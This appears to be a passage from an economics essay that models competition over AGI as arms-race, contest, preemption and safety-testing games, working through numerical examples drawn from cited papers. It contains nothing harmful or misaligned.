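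Talk can help countries avoid an arms race even when nobody can check what they say. Every country wants its rival to stay unarmed, which gives them all a reason to send the same reassuring message, and a message that everyone sends conveys no information. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the messages differ, because countries with intermediate costs of arming care most about matching what the other side does. These "fairly tough" countries announce that they are hawks. Very tough countries, which plan to arm, pretend to be doves, and ordinary countries say truthfully that they are doves. If both countries send the hawkish message, both stay unarmed, but if only one does, both arm. If both send the dovish message, ordinary countries stay unarmed and accept a small risk that the rival is very tough and will arm.

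The hawkish announcement removes the intermediate types from the pool of possible doves, and the gap they leave stops the contagion. When committed racers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost nothing. Baliga and Sjöström cite Germany's 1935 naval accord with Britain as a case of insincere dovishness, in which Hitler signed a limit he did not intend to respect. A government would need strong nerves to rely on a subtle equilibrium in which the most aggressive countries sound just like the peaceful ones, and they don't claim that governments reason this way explicitly.

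### When the uncertainty is about a shared fact

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each country has its own costs and benefits, and learning about the rival's tells it nothing about its own. That suits differences in what governments want, but not disagreement about the date of a breakthrough, which both sides are trying to estimate. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) provides the theory for that case. In a global game, each player receives a slightly inaccurate private signal of the payoffs they share, and knows that the other does too.

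The reasoning in a simple investment example from Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) carries over to the RAND model. Suppose $c$ is 10 and each country sees $d$ with a small error. A country that sees a number above 10 accelerates whatever it expects its rival to do. A country that sees exactly 10 thinks its rival is equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower number, so it expects the rival to accelerate with probability at least one half. Its expected gain from accelerating is at least $10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 5$, so it accelerates, and so do countries that see slightly less than 10. The cutoff keeps falling until a country exactly at the cutoff no longer gains from accelerating, which happens at 5.

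The same logic works upwards from low values of $d$. A country that sees a value below zero holds back whatever it expects its rival to do, perhaps because it thinks coming second is better. A country that sees exactly zero expects accelerating to leave it worse off, so it holds back too, and repeating this reasoning extends the range in which countries hold back up to 5. The game therefore has a single prediction even when the errors are tiny: a country accelerates if $d$ looks larger than $c/2$ and otherwise holds back.

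Van Damme and Carlsson prove the general version for games with two players and two choices. As the errors shrink to zero, the players must choose the risk-dominant outcome. In a symmetric game, this is the outcome reached when each player picks its best action assuming the other is equally likely to choose either one. Both governments therefore hold back when $d$ is 4 but race when it is 6, even though they would still prefer mutual restraint.

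That prediction relies on a common prior, under which players are right to think either signal equally likely to be the higher one. Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008), in *Investor Sentiments*, drop the common prior and find that behaviour then depends on how likely each player thinks it is that the other's outlook is more optimistic than their own. If both players put this probability at $s$, the cutoff in the race moves from $c/2$ to $(1-s)c$. At $s = 0.8$, it falls to 2, so two governments with a $d$ of 4 would race if each thought it 80% likely that the other was more optimistic.

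At least one of them must be wrong, but better intelligence about $d$ wouldn't help. Izmalkov and Yildiz show that the effect persists even when the players' errors become arbitrarily small and both know that the signals are unbiased. The effect depends on which player each believes is more enthusiastic, however small the difference. Rivals in a security competition seem especially prone to believing that the other side is more enthusiastic, since each tends to see its own programme as a response to the other's.

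Laboratory results give some reason to doubt the pessimistic part of the theory. Szkup and Trevino's *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* reports that when subjects receive very precise information, their behaviour approaches the efficient equilibrium rather than the risk-dominant one. If governments behaved like that, they would also hold back at a $d$ of 6. But an investment game is an imperfect comparison for a race. Izmalkov and Yildiz interpret similar experiments as evidence that subjects expect others to be optimistic. That expectation helps people cooperate in an investment game, but expecting a rival to be keen to race makes cooperation harder.

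### A race that starts by mistake

In a 2026 chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the supposed AI race between the United States and China rests on a mistaken picture of Chinese aims. His earlier paper with Cave, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), treats both the race narrative and an actual race as sources of risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes a similar view of Chinese aims and urges the United States to avoid provoking a race.

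In the two-choice model, how much a mistaken American belief about China matters depends on the American government's own $d$. If $d$ is below $c$, the false belief could be the entire cause of American acceleration, and correcting it could end the race. If $d$ is above $c$, the United States would accelerate even if it knew China was holding back, so correcting the belief would not change American policy.

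Public statements don't settle which case applies. The same paper quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds like a belief in a very large $A - B$. It also cites a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. An official could support such a programme because the prize is enormous or because China might start one first. Only the second reason would disappear if China turned out not to be racing. In a coordination game, a country's choice depends on whether it expects China to speed up, so China would raise $q$ even if it accelerated for purely industrial reasons rather than to reach superintelligence.

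The natural reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a mistaken belief still changes behaviour, and may become true. Suppose both governments are sceptics with a $d$ of 4 and a $c$ of 10, but the American one wrongly puts the chance of Chinese acceleration at 70%. This exceeds its 60% threshold, so it accelerates. China sees this and now gains 4 by accelerating too. American analysts can then cite China's acceleration as proof that they were right, although China is only reacting. Morris and Shin describe the general pattern, in which beliefs motivate actions that bring about what the believers expected.

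The reply is correct, but it makes getting the original belief right more important. A government that expects its rival to respond should need more evidence before it accelerates. Take South's payoffs from the earlier table and suppose that the rival can see South's choice and match it. If South accelerates, it gets 20 either way. If it holds back, it gets 30 against another sceptic and 16 against a believer. South should then accelerate only if it thinks the rival is more than 71% likely to be a believer. The American government in this example put that probability at 70%, so it would have done better to wait. The calculation ignores any head start South would get from moving first, and including one would lower the 71% threshold.

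Timing also affects what would correct the mistake. Before either country has accelerated, evidence that lowers the American estimate from 70% to 55% is enough. Once both are accelerating and can see each other doing so, proof that the rival began as a sceptic gives neither a reason to slow down alone. Each would slow down only if it expected the other to do the same, which is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasise verifying what countries do.

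## Choosing how much to spend: when a stronger belief makes the rival escalate or withdraw

In the basic two-choice race, a keen rival could never make effort pointless, and South accelerated once it was confident that North would. A government that chooses the size of its budget can also keep competing but spend less, because the other side's spending has made each extra unit of its own spending less likely to change the outcome.

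### Solving the contest with unequal prizes

Economists call the share-of-effort contest from the first section a Tullock contest. Let North's prize be $V_1$ and South's $V_2$, and suppose each government knows both figures and neither treats the other's as evidence. The first section's condition for a best response now gives one equation for each side:

$$\frac{V_1x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2}=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{V_2x_1}{(x_1+x_2)^2}=1$$

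Dividing one equation by the other gives $x_1/x_2 = V_1/V_2$, so the budgets stand in the same ratio as the prizes. Baik (2004), in *Two-Player Asymmetric Contests with Ratio-Form Contest Success Functions*, proves this for a wider family of contests. (It is also what tempts analysts to infer beliefs from budgets.) Substituting back gives the efforts themselves:

$$x_1=\frac{V_1^2V_2}{(V_1+V_2)^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_2=\frac{V_1V_2^2}{(V_1+V_2)^2}$$

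With South's prize fixed at 100, the results are:

| North's prize | North spends | South spends | South's chance of winning | South's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 200 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 33% | 11.1 |
| 400 | 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |

South spends most when both governments value the prize equally. Its spending equals its own valuation multiplied by both sides' chances of winning, and the product of those chances is largest at even odds. If the government that values the prize more raises its valuation further, the odds become less even and the other government spends less. But the decline is gradual. When North values the prize four times as much as South does, South still spends almost two thirds of what it would spend if North's valuation matched its own.

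Baik, in *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players*, finds the same pattern for a broad class of formulas. As one player values the prize more, the other spends more until the contest is even, then reduces its spending. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, likewise finds that both sides spend more when the underdog values the prize more, but that the favourite spends more and the underdog less when the favourite does.

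In Nti's model, a believer who values the prize at 200 and a sceptic who values it at 100 spend 66.7 in total. Adding 50 to the believer's valuation raises the total by 4.8, while adding 50 to the sceptic's raises it by 19. Convincing a doubtful government that AGI will decide the century would therefore intensify this contest more than strengthening the conviction of the side that already believes it.

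Disagreement does not always reduce total spending. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue that the general claim, that differences between contestants reduce total effort, has no robust theoretical basis, at least in one-off contests. Total effort here is half the harmonic mean of the prizes, $V_1V_2/(V_1+V_2)$. Prizes of 200 and 100 produce total spending of about 67, compared with 75 for two prizes of 150 and 50 for two prizes of 100. Ending the disagreement therefore lowers total spending if the believer comes down to the sceptic's estimate, but raises it if they meet in the middle.

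A government favoured to win because of greater ability spends less than one equally favoured because it values the prize more. Suppose both governments value the prize at 100, but each unit North spends counts double. Both then spend 22.2, and North wins two times in three. South's spending and odds are the same as they were against a rival that valued the prize at 200, but North spends half as much as that rival did. The rival spent more because it believed it had more to win.

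A higher cost of effort affects a player's choices in the same way as a belief that the prize is smaller. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives each player its own valuation and its own cost per unit of effort, so a player that values the prize at 100 and pays 2 per unit makes the same choices as one that values it at 50 and pays 1. If export controls double the price a government pays for computing power, they change its odds as much as halving the value it places on the prize would. Whether its rival then spends more or less depends on which of them was ahead to begin with.

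In a Tullock contest with two players, the sceptic always spends something, but with three players the sceptic may spend nothing. If two believers each value the prize at 200, they spend 50 each, and against that total of 100 the first unit of effort is not worth its cost to anyone who values the prize at 100 or less. This result relies on every unit of effort costing the same. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), the first units cost almost nothing, and in the only equilibrium with positive efforts, everyone who has chosen to continue spends something.

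### If one side commits first

So far the governments have chosen their budgets without seeing each other's. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, asks what happens when one of them can commit in advance. He finds that a favourite commits to more effort than it would otherwise choose, and an underdog to less. With prizes of 200 and 100, the difference is large:

| Order of moves | North spends | South spends | North's payoff | South's payoff |
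|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 44.4 | 22.2 | 88.9 | 11.1 |
| North first | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| South first | 37.5 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 12.5 |

If North can commit, it spends just enough to make South give up. If South commits first, it chooses a small budget, and North no longer needs a large one. Both governments prefer that South commit first. Baik also lets the players choose when to move, and finds that they then spend less in a lopsided contest than when they move at the same time.

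The first mover needs a budget that the other side can see and that it cannot quietly change later, which is difficult for a government research programme. Visibility can also make matters worse when there are more than two players. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) shows that, among identical players, revealing earlier efforts to later movers raises total effort, because early movers spend more to discourage those who follow. With two identical players the order makes no difference, but five who move in sequence spend more in total than twenty-four who move at once.

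### When the larger effort surely wins

A Tullock contest leaves a lot to luck. Making it more decisive lowers the sceptic's payoff, which reaches zero sooner when the rivals disagree about the prize. If both efforts are raised to a power $R$, South's equilibrium payoff is $V_2\,p_2(1-Rp_1)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two sides' chances of winning. With equal prizes, this stays positive until $R$ reaches 2. If South values the prize at 100 and its rival values it at 200, the payoff reaches zero at about 1.38. Above that, South would do better to spend nothing, so this equilibrium fails and at least one side must choose its budget at random. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) study such equilibria for high values of $R$ in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*.

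The all-pay auction is the extreme case, in which the highest effort always wins and everybody pays. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, note that economists use it widely to model research races. Neither side can choose a predictable budget, because if South were known to spend 40, North would spend slightly more and South would waste its money.

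When North values the prize at 200 and South values it at 100, North picks a budget at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. South stays out half the time and otherwise picks a budget the same way. If South spends $x$, it wins with probability $x/100$, so its expected winnings equal its spending and it is indifferent between all these budgets. If North spends $x$, it wins with probability $0.5 + x/200$, so its expected payoff is $200(0.5+x/200)-x = 100$ for any budget in this range.

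On average North spends 50 and South 25. If both prizes were 100, each side would spend 50 on average, so North's stronger belief halves South's spending and leaves North's unchanged. If North's prize rises to 400, South stays out three quarters of the time, but North still spends 50 on average because it never needs to spend more than the most South could justify. Total spending therefore falls as North's belief strengthens, whereas in the Tullock contest it rises.

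Luck matters too much in research for the all-pay auction to be a realistic model of the race to AGI. The auction does show that "the winner takes all" and "the larger budget wins" are separate assumptions. The sceptic withdraws mostly because of the second assumption, which is harder to defend.

### When effort brings the breakthrough closer

The contests so far leave out time. In the next model, each unit of effort adds $h$ to a player's hazard rate, so spending affects both when the breakthrough arrives and who makes it. If South's effort is $x$, North's is $y$, the discount rate is $r$ and the prize is $V$, South's expected discounted prize is $Vhx/(r+h(x+y))$. Whether South escalates or withdraws now depends on when it pays for its effort.

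Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumes that firms pay for all their research at the start. If effort costs $x^2/2$, South's payoff is

$$\frac{Vhx}{r+h(x+y)}-\frac{x^2}{2}$$

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reply that kept Loury's title, assume instead that firms pay continuously until somebody succeeds. They also include a fixed cost of entry, which can wait. The payoff becomes

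$$\frac{Vhx-x^2/2}{r+h(x+y)}$$

In a numerical illustration that comes from neither paper, let $h$ be 0.1, $r$ be 0.05 and $V$ be 10. South's best replies are:

| North's effort | South's reply, running costs | South's reply, up-front costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

(The levels in the two columns aren't comparable, since one cost recurs every year and the other doesn't. What matters is how each column changes.)

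Under running costs, South always works harder when its rival becomes keener. Lee and Wilde prove this in general. Under up-front costs, South's effort first rises and then falls as the rival becomes keener. Loury shows that the turning point comes when a firm's own hazard rate equals its rivals' combined hazard rate plus the discount rate. If the discount rate were zero, the up-front race would have the same odds as a Tullock contest. A positive discount rate has the same effect as another rival, because it reduces the value of the prize over time even when nobody else is pursuing it.

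The reason for the difference shows up in the condition for the best effort under running costs, which rearranges to

$$x = h(V-W)$$

where $W$ is South's payoff from being in the race. A breakthrough gives South $V$ but ends a race that was itself worth something. When North works harder, South is likely to lose sooner, so $W$ falls and South has less reason to take its time. Against rival efforts of 0, 1 and 3, $W$ is 3.8, 2.1 and 1.1. A faster race also means that South pays its yearly bill for fewer years. Under up-front costs South gets no such saving, because it has paid in full even if it loses the next morning.

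The effects are smaller when North also adjusts its effort in response to South's. If North's prize rises from 10 to 40 while South's stays at 10, South's equilibrium effort rises from 0.77 to 0.86 under running costs and falls from 1.57 to 1.43 under up-front costs. A modeller who assumes the wrong cost structure would therefore get the direction of South's change in effort wrong, but would not be far off on its size.

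In AI development, a data centre is mostly an up-front cost, while salaries and electricity are running costs. But Lee and Wilde's result depends on running costs that stop when somebody wins. If South would keep its programme going after losing, perhaps to catch up or because the technology is useful anyway, it pays the yearly bill forever. The expected bill is then the same however hard North works, so Loury's model applies even though South pays annually. Governments seldom close a strategic programme when a rival succeeds first, so the up-front model is probably closer to how they would behave than their accounts suggest.

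A sceptic that expects AGI late reacts differently from one that doubts the size of the prize. Suppose South agrees that the prize is 10 but thinks each unit of effort, by either side, adds only 0.02 to the hazard rate. Under running costs, South spends between 0.19 and 0.20 whatever North does, because a year's effort is worth little to it. Under up-front costs, its spending falls steadily, from 1.54 when North does nothing to 0.72 when North's effort is 10. A government that merely expects AGI late is therefore hard to provoke into spending more in either version.

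Loury also found that firms invest more than would be best for them jointly, partly because they duplicate each other's work. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a much more flexible model of risky research, in which breakthroughs arrive inefficiently early. In both models, the competitors share the same view of the prize. If they disagree about it, there is no single standard for how much investment is too much.

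### Fear of losing and the cost of entry

Once effort affects timing, the best level of effort depends on the payoffs from winning and losing themselves, as well as on the prize, which is the gap between them. In the running-cost race above, the winner got 10 and the loser got 0, measured from the present situation. If the winner instead gains 5 and the loser loses 5, the prize is still 10, but South's replies to rival efforts of 0, 1 and 3 become 0.37, 0.68 and 0.83.

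The frightened South does less when North is not working, since it has only 5 to gain from hurrying. Once North starts to work, South reacts much more strongly, because every year in the race now carries a risk of an outcome worse than the present. A government that regards AGI mainly as a threat in the wrong hands would look relaxed, and could easily be mistaken for sceptical, until its rival moved, and would then escalate quickly.

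Fixed costs can make a rival withdraw instead. Suppose South must pay 0.5 to enter. When North's effort is 10, South's payoff before this fee is 0.39 with up-front costs and 0.44 with running costs, so it stays out in both cases. It does so whenever North's effort is above about 8.5. A player can thus keep raising its effort as its rival's effort rises, as in Lee and Wilde's model, and then suddenly cut it to zero.

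Fear of losing does little to prevent this exit. The South that stands to lose 5 would gain only 0.42 by entering against a rival effort of 10, because North will almost certainly win either way. Once South has paid the entry cost, however, that cost no longer affects its decision, so a sceptic that already has chip factories and research laboratories is much harder to drive out than one that still has to build them.

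### Being behind

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a player's chance of success depends only on what it is doing now, so ten years of past research give it no advantage over a newcomer. Jennifer Reinganum later let firms vary their spending over time and respond to each other. Her survey of the field, *The Timing of Innovation* (1989), covers this extension alongside the two earlier models. But Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that past spending doesn't affect current chances in her models either.

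In the first model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's hazard rate grows with the time it has spent on research, and the patent is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two. The firm that started slightly earlier will always have more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against competition. Both firms can foresee that the follower would have to quit then, so the follower quits at once, although its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's. If the research has several stages, the follower may stay in the race because it can finish a stage first and jump ahead.

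Extending the running-cost race shows how being behind affects a sceptic's effort. The earlier numbers still apply, with the winner gaining 10 and the loser nothing, but winning now takes two successive breakthroughs. Solving backwards from the last step gives South's effort in each position, first against a rival whose prize is also 10 and then against a believer whose prize is 40. These figures are illustrative and are not a published result.

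| Position | Rival's prize is 10 | Rival's prize is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both need two breakthroughs | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| South needs one, North two | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| South needs two, North one | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Both need one | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The first column matches the classic results. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find that in a two-stage race both firms speed up if the follower catches the leader. Here, the leader's 0.64 and the follower's 0.21 both rise to 0.77.

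In the second column, the effect of a keener rival depends on how many breakthroughs South, the sceptic, still needs. When South needs only one more, a keener rival makes it speed up, as Lee and Wilde would predict. When it needs two, a keener rival makes it slow down, even though costs still stop when somebody wins. This is because South's next breakthrough would only take it to the final stage of the race, which is worth 2.3 to South against a rival like itself but 1.4 against the believer.

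A believer also tends to get ahead because it spends more. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, show that relative valuations and discount rates help determine who wins, and that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. A sceptic that spends little in such a race doesn't necessarily consider the prize small, since it may have recognised that it would lose.

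A follower can also gamble instead of changing how much it spends. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) lets players choose risky moves and finds that a follower who isn't far behind stays in the contest, hoping that a risky move will close the gap. Spending figures alone would miss this kind of escalation, and they would also miss a government that keeps its budget constant but goes faster by taking fewer safety precautions.

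### Overconfidence about one's own odds

So far, North and South have disagreed only about the prize, but rivals can also disagree about the odds of winning it. Suppose both value the prize at 100 in a Tullock contest, and North wrongly believes that each unit it spends counts double. South knows the truth and knows what North believes. North spends about 23 and South about 25. North thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, but its true chance is 48%. South correctly puts its own chance at 52%, so the two estimates add up to 117%.

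North's overconfidence makes it spend slightly less than the 25 it otherwise would, because it thinks it is comfortably ahead. Overconfidence makes an underdog spend more. If South values the prize at 100 and North at 400, a realistic South spends 16. A South that thinks its effort counts double spends about 24, because it thinks the contest is closer than it is, and North responds by raising its spending from 64 to about 74. An underdog's inflated view of its own engineers can thus cancel the withdrawal that its lower valuation of the prize would otherwise cause.

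Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, study a newcomer who is unsure of his ability and has to win two rounds. They find that overconfidence can raise his effort in both rounds and so make him more likely to win. An early success increases his overconfidence if he was initially unlikely to be highly able, and reduces it otherwise. They had promotion within organisations in mind, but a government whose laboratory has just had an unexpected success is in a similar position.

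### Conditions for escalation and withdrawal

The table lists the conditions that determine how a sceptic responds to a keen believer. Several can apply at once. In the examples above, facing a fixed cost or being far behind changed the sceptic's effort much more than the timing of payments did.

| Feature of the race | Sceptic maintains or raises its spending | Sceptic cuts its spending or leaves |
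|---|---|---|
| Gap between the prizes, in a Tullock contest | The gap narrows | The gap widens |
| Decisiveness | Luck matters, so any cut is small | The larger effort surely wins |
| Commitment | The believer's budget is secret or easy to change | The believer commits first and in public |
| Costs, in a single-step race | Payments stop when somebody wins | Payment is up front or continues after a loss |
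| Source of the doubt, with running costs | The size of the prize, which leaves room to react | Neither: a sceptic about timing hardly reacts |
| Effect of losing | The loser ends up worse off than now | The loser ends up much as it is now |
| Fixed cost | Already paid | Large and still to be paid |
| Position | Ahead, or level with one step to go | Behind, or level with several steps to go |
| View of its own ability | Overconfident while the underdog | Realistic about poor odds |

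## Choosing when to move and when to quit

Larger budgets make a technology improve faster, but someone still has to decide when it is good enough to use and when a losing programme has cost too much. Economists study these decisions with two kinds of timing game. In a preemption game, each player wants to move just before the other. In a war of attrition, each player pays to stay in and hopes the other quits first. In both games, a player's best time to move or quit depends on when it expects its rival to do so, so a mistake about the rival's beliefs can do more damage than in the spending contests.

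### Moving just before the rival

Suppose North and South can each deploy a new system, and the first to deploy takes the prize. Player $i$ gets a leader payoff $L_i(t)$ if it moves first at date $t$, and a follower payoff $F_i(t)$ if its rival moves first at that date. Player $i$ would rather come second until $L_i(t)$ first reaches $F_i(t)$, which is its earliest date worth moving.

In an invented example, the system will be fully ready in year 8. Deploying it early costs the square of the number of years by which it is early, and the follower gets nothing. A player that values the prize at $V$ then has the leader payoff

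$$L(t) = V - (8-t)^2$$

North, the believer, puts $V$ at 36, so the earliest it would move is year 2. South, the sceptic, puts $V$ at 4, so the earliest it would move is year 6. Without a rival, either would wait until year 8.

If both put $V$ at 36, neither could safely wait. If North planned to deploy in year 5, South would gain by deploying slightly earlier, which would give North a reason to move earlier still. This continues back to year 2, when deploying so early removes the whole advantage of leading over following. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that the threat of preemption equalises the two firms' payoffs in this way, though the result does not generally extend to more than two firms.

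Disagreement gives North more time. South won't move before year 6, so North can wait until just before then and keep 32 of the 36. But if North misjudges South's beliefs and thinks South could move as early as year 3, it moves just before year 3. It then keeps only 11, which is 21 less, and loses three years of preparation.

How much North, the believer, values the prize does not affect the date here. If it valued the prize at 100, it would still move just before year 6. But if South, the sceptic, raised its valuation from 4 to 16, North would have to move before year 4. Persuading the sceptic that the prize is large therefore hastens deployment.

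North could also lose by underestimating South's eagerness. If North planned to deploy just before year 7 and South guessed this, South could deploy first and North would lose the full 32. In this example, North loses more by underestimating its rival's eagerness than by overestimating it, which pushes a nervous government towards haste.

Fudenberg and Tirole also find that when the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can wait for the late date that is best for them jointly, instead of trying to preempt each other. A firm gains little from moving early if its rival can copy the move at once.

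### When dates and progress are hidden

North will seldom know South's earliest date. Suppose it thinks that South will move at a constant hazard rate $h$. By waiting a little longer, North avoids some of the cost of haste but risks losing everything it would have gained by leading. It should deploy when the two balance:

$$2(8-t) = h\left[36-(8-t)^2\right]$$

North waits until about year 6.3 if $h$ is 10% a year, but deploys at about year 3.7 if $h$ is 50%. Vague fear of a rival thus has much the same effect as a definite but mistaken belief about when the rival will move. The calculation is incomplete because South's chance of moving should depend on when South expects North to move, so a full solution has to find South's chance of moving and North's timing together.

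*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai 2022) models two players who cannot see each other's findings or actions. They start with the same estimate of whether a project is good, and each can pay to investigate before choosing either an irreversible risky action or a safe one. The first to take the risky action earns more.

A player without a rival would investigate until it was confident enough to decide. With a rival, players who start out somewhat pessimistic investigate for a while, then stop at a random moment and take the risky action. If they start out fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which neither investigates and each immediately chooses at random between the risky and the safe action. Bai finds that this equilibrium exists even when investigation costs nothing, because investigating still takes time, which gives the rival a chance to act first. Subsidising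 safety tests might therefore do little to encourage testing by a laboratory whose main objection is the delay.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a disaster that harms both sides. Deploying AGI costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe and gives the country that deployed it $V$. Otherwise both countries lose $D$, whichever of them deployed it. If the follower gets no share of the benefits, the payoffs are

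$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = -(1-\pi)D$$

A country faces the same expected damage from disaster whether it leads or follows, so this damage doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better than following whenever $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$, however large $D$ is. But leading has a positive expected value only when $V$ exceeds $[I+(1-\pi)D]/\pi$. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because a country there would deploy at an expected loss to avoid coming second.

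For example, let $\pi$ be 0.8, $I$ be 10 and $D$ be 100. The thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. If $V$ is 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each country would rather deploy a dangerous system than let the other do it. Doubling $D$ leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 62.5. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe does not deter the race and even widens the range in which countries deploy at a loss.

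That conclusion omits the case where neither country deploys, because Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given and compares only leading with following. If neither does, both get 0, which is better than losing 14. So at a $V$ of 20, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, provided that each country expects the other to hold back for good. This is the same coordination game as in the RAND model, where a larger disaster makes breaking restraint less attractive.

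Tan's argument is stronger if both countries expect $V$ to keep rising. If both foresee that it will reach 40, where deploying is worthwhile even for a country with no rival, each will want to deploy just before the other. The same reasoning as in the year-8 example would then bring deployment back to 12.5. If neither country expects $V$ ever to pass 37.5, that reasoning has no starting point. The size of the disaster therefore matters after all, because it determines how valuable AGI must become before a country with no rival would deploy it.

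The model cannot determine which case is more likely. Tan places the model in the tradition of real options, the study of when to make an irreversible investment while its value is still uncertain. The right to invest later is valuable in that tradition because waiting can reveal that the investment would be a bad idea. Tan lets $V$ fluctuate at random but derives both thresholds from payoffs at a single moment, and leaves it to future research to value the option to wait.

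Both countries in the model see the same $V$. If they disagree about it, the suicide region can shrink or disappear. In an extension of Tan's example, South always estimates $V$ at half of North's figure. South would rather lead than follow once its own estimate passes 12.5, which happens when North's passes 25. North can therefore wait until its estimate is almost 25 instead of deploying at 12.5. It still deploys at an expected loss, but the loss is 10 instead of 20. If South's estimate is a third of North's or less, North never has to deploy at a loss. As before, North gets this benefit only if it knows that South is a sceptic.

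Disagreement about safety has the opposite effect. Tan's cancellation requires the system to be equally safe whoever deploys it. If each country puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, letting the rival lead looks more dangerous, and the lower threshold falls from 12.5 to zero. Each would deploy a system with no economic value to stop the other from deploying a less safe one. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", and it grows with $D$. The two countries can't both be right about being the safer one. A country that put its rival's chance of a safe deployment at 0.9 and its own at 0.8 would not want to lead until $V$ reached 25.

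Tan suggests two ways to close the gap. In this example, if the follower received 40% of the benefits, both thresholds would be 62.5 and nobody would have to deploy at a loss. A penalty of 200 for a country that deployed unsafely would also raise the lower threshold to 62.5. Tan concedes that no actor could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Sharing the benefits looks more feasible, but the follower would have to trust the leader to keep its promise just after gaining a decisive advantage.

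### Waiting for the rival to test first

In Tan's model, the follower learns nothing useful from the leader's deployment and can't escape its consequences. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) changes both assumptions in a model of two firms over two periods. Each firm has a technology that is unsafe with probability $\lambda$, and it can either deploy immediately or spend the first period testing privately. A test detects an unsafe technology with probability $\beta$ and never flags a safe one as unsafe. Deployment always reveals whether the technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period.

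A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe technology and pays a liability $L$ for an unsafe one. Firms that deploy together split the profits and liabilities equally. A firm that deployed safely in the first period keeps a market share of $k > 1/2$ if its rival enters later. The risks of the two technologies can be correlated because many AI systems derive from the same few models.

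Choi and colleagues concentrate on cases in which deploying immediately loses money on average in the first period. If tests are perfect, the firms would then do best jointly by waiting. But each deploys immediately, whatever the other does, if

$$\delta\left(k-\tfrac12\right)\Pr(\text{both safe}) > \lambda L-(1-\lambda)$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on second-period payoffs. The left side is the future gain from being first, and the right side is the expected first-period loss. The gain depends on both technologies being safe because a head start is worth nothing if the rival's product fails anyway.

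Suppose $\lambda$ is 55%, $L$ and $\delta$ are 1, and $k$ is 90%. The expected loss is 0.10. If the risks are perfectly correlated, both technologies are safe 45% of the time, the gain is 0.18, and both firms rush. If the risks are independent, both technologies are safe 20% of the time and the gain is 0.08. Neither firm would then deploy alone, but each would deploy if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out", and it occurs when the gain is between half the expected loss and the full expected loss.

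The table gives one firm's expected payoff in this independent case and in a second case where the opposite problem arises. The second case has perfectly correlated risks, a $\lambda$ of 60%, tests that detect 75% of unsafe technologies, and a $k$ of 60%. The figures are worked examples from the published formulas.

| | Rival deploys now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent risks: deploy now** | 0.30 | 0.33 |
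| **Independent risks: wait and test** | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| **Correlated risks: deploy now** | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **Correlated risks: wait and test** | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When risks are correlated, a firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does, because if the rival deploys, the firm learns without risk whether its own technology is safe. Both firms therefore wait and get 0.07 each, although each would get 0.10 if both deployed. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. They find that, for a given head start, firms race when the risk is low, enter too little when it is higher, and rightly hold back when it is higher still. With $L$ and $\delta$ at 1, that last range begins at a $\lambda$ of about 73%.

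The word "insufficient" refers to the firms' joint profits. Choi and colleagues find that when a failure would greatly harm society, it is best for neither firm to deploy in the first period, unless second-period payoffs carry a very large weight. Learning by deployment also requires that a firm can withdraw a bad product. A firm can withdraw a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but not a system that has escaped human control.

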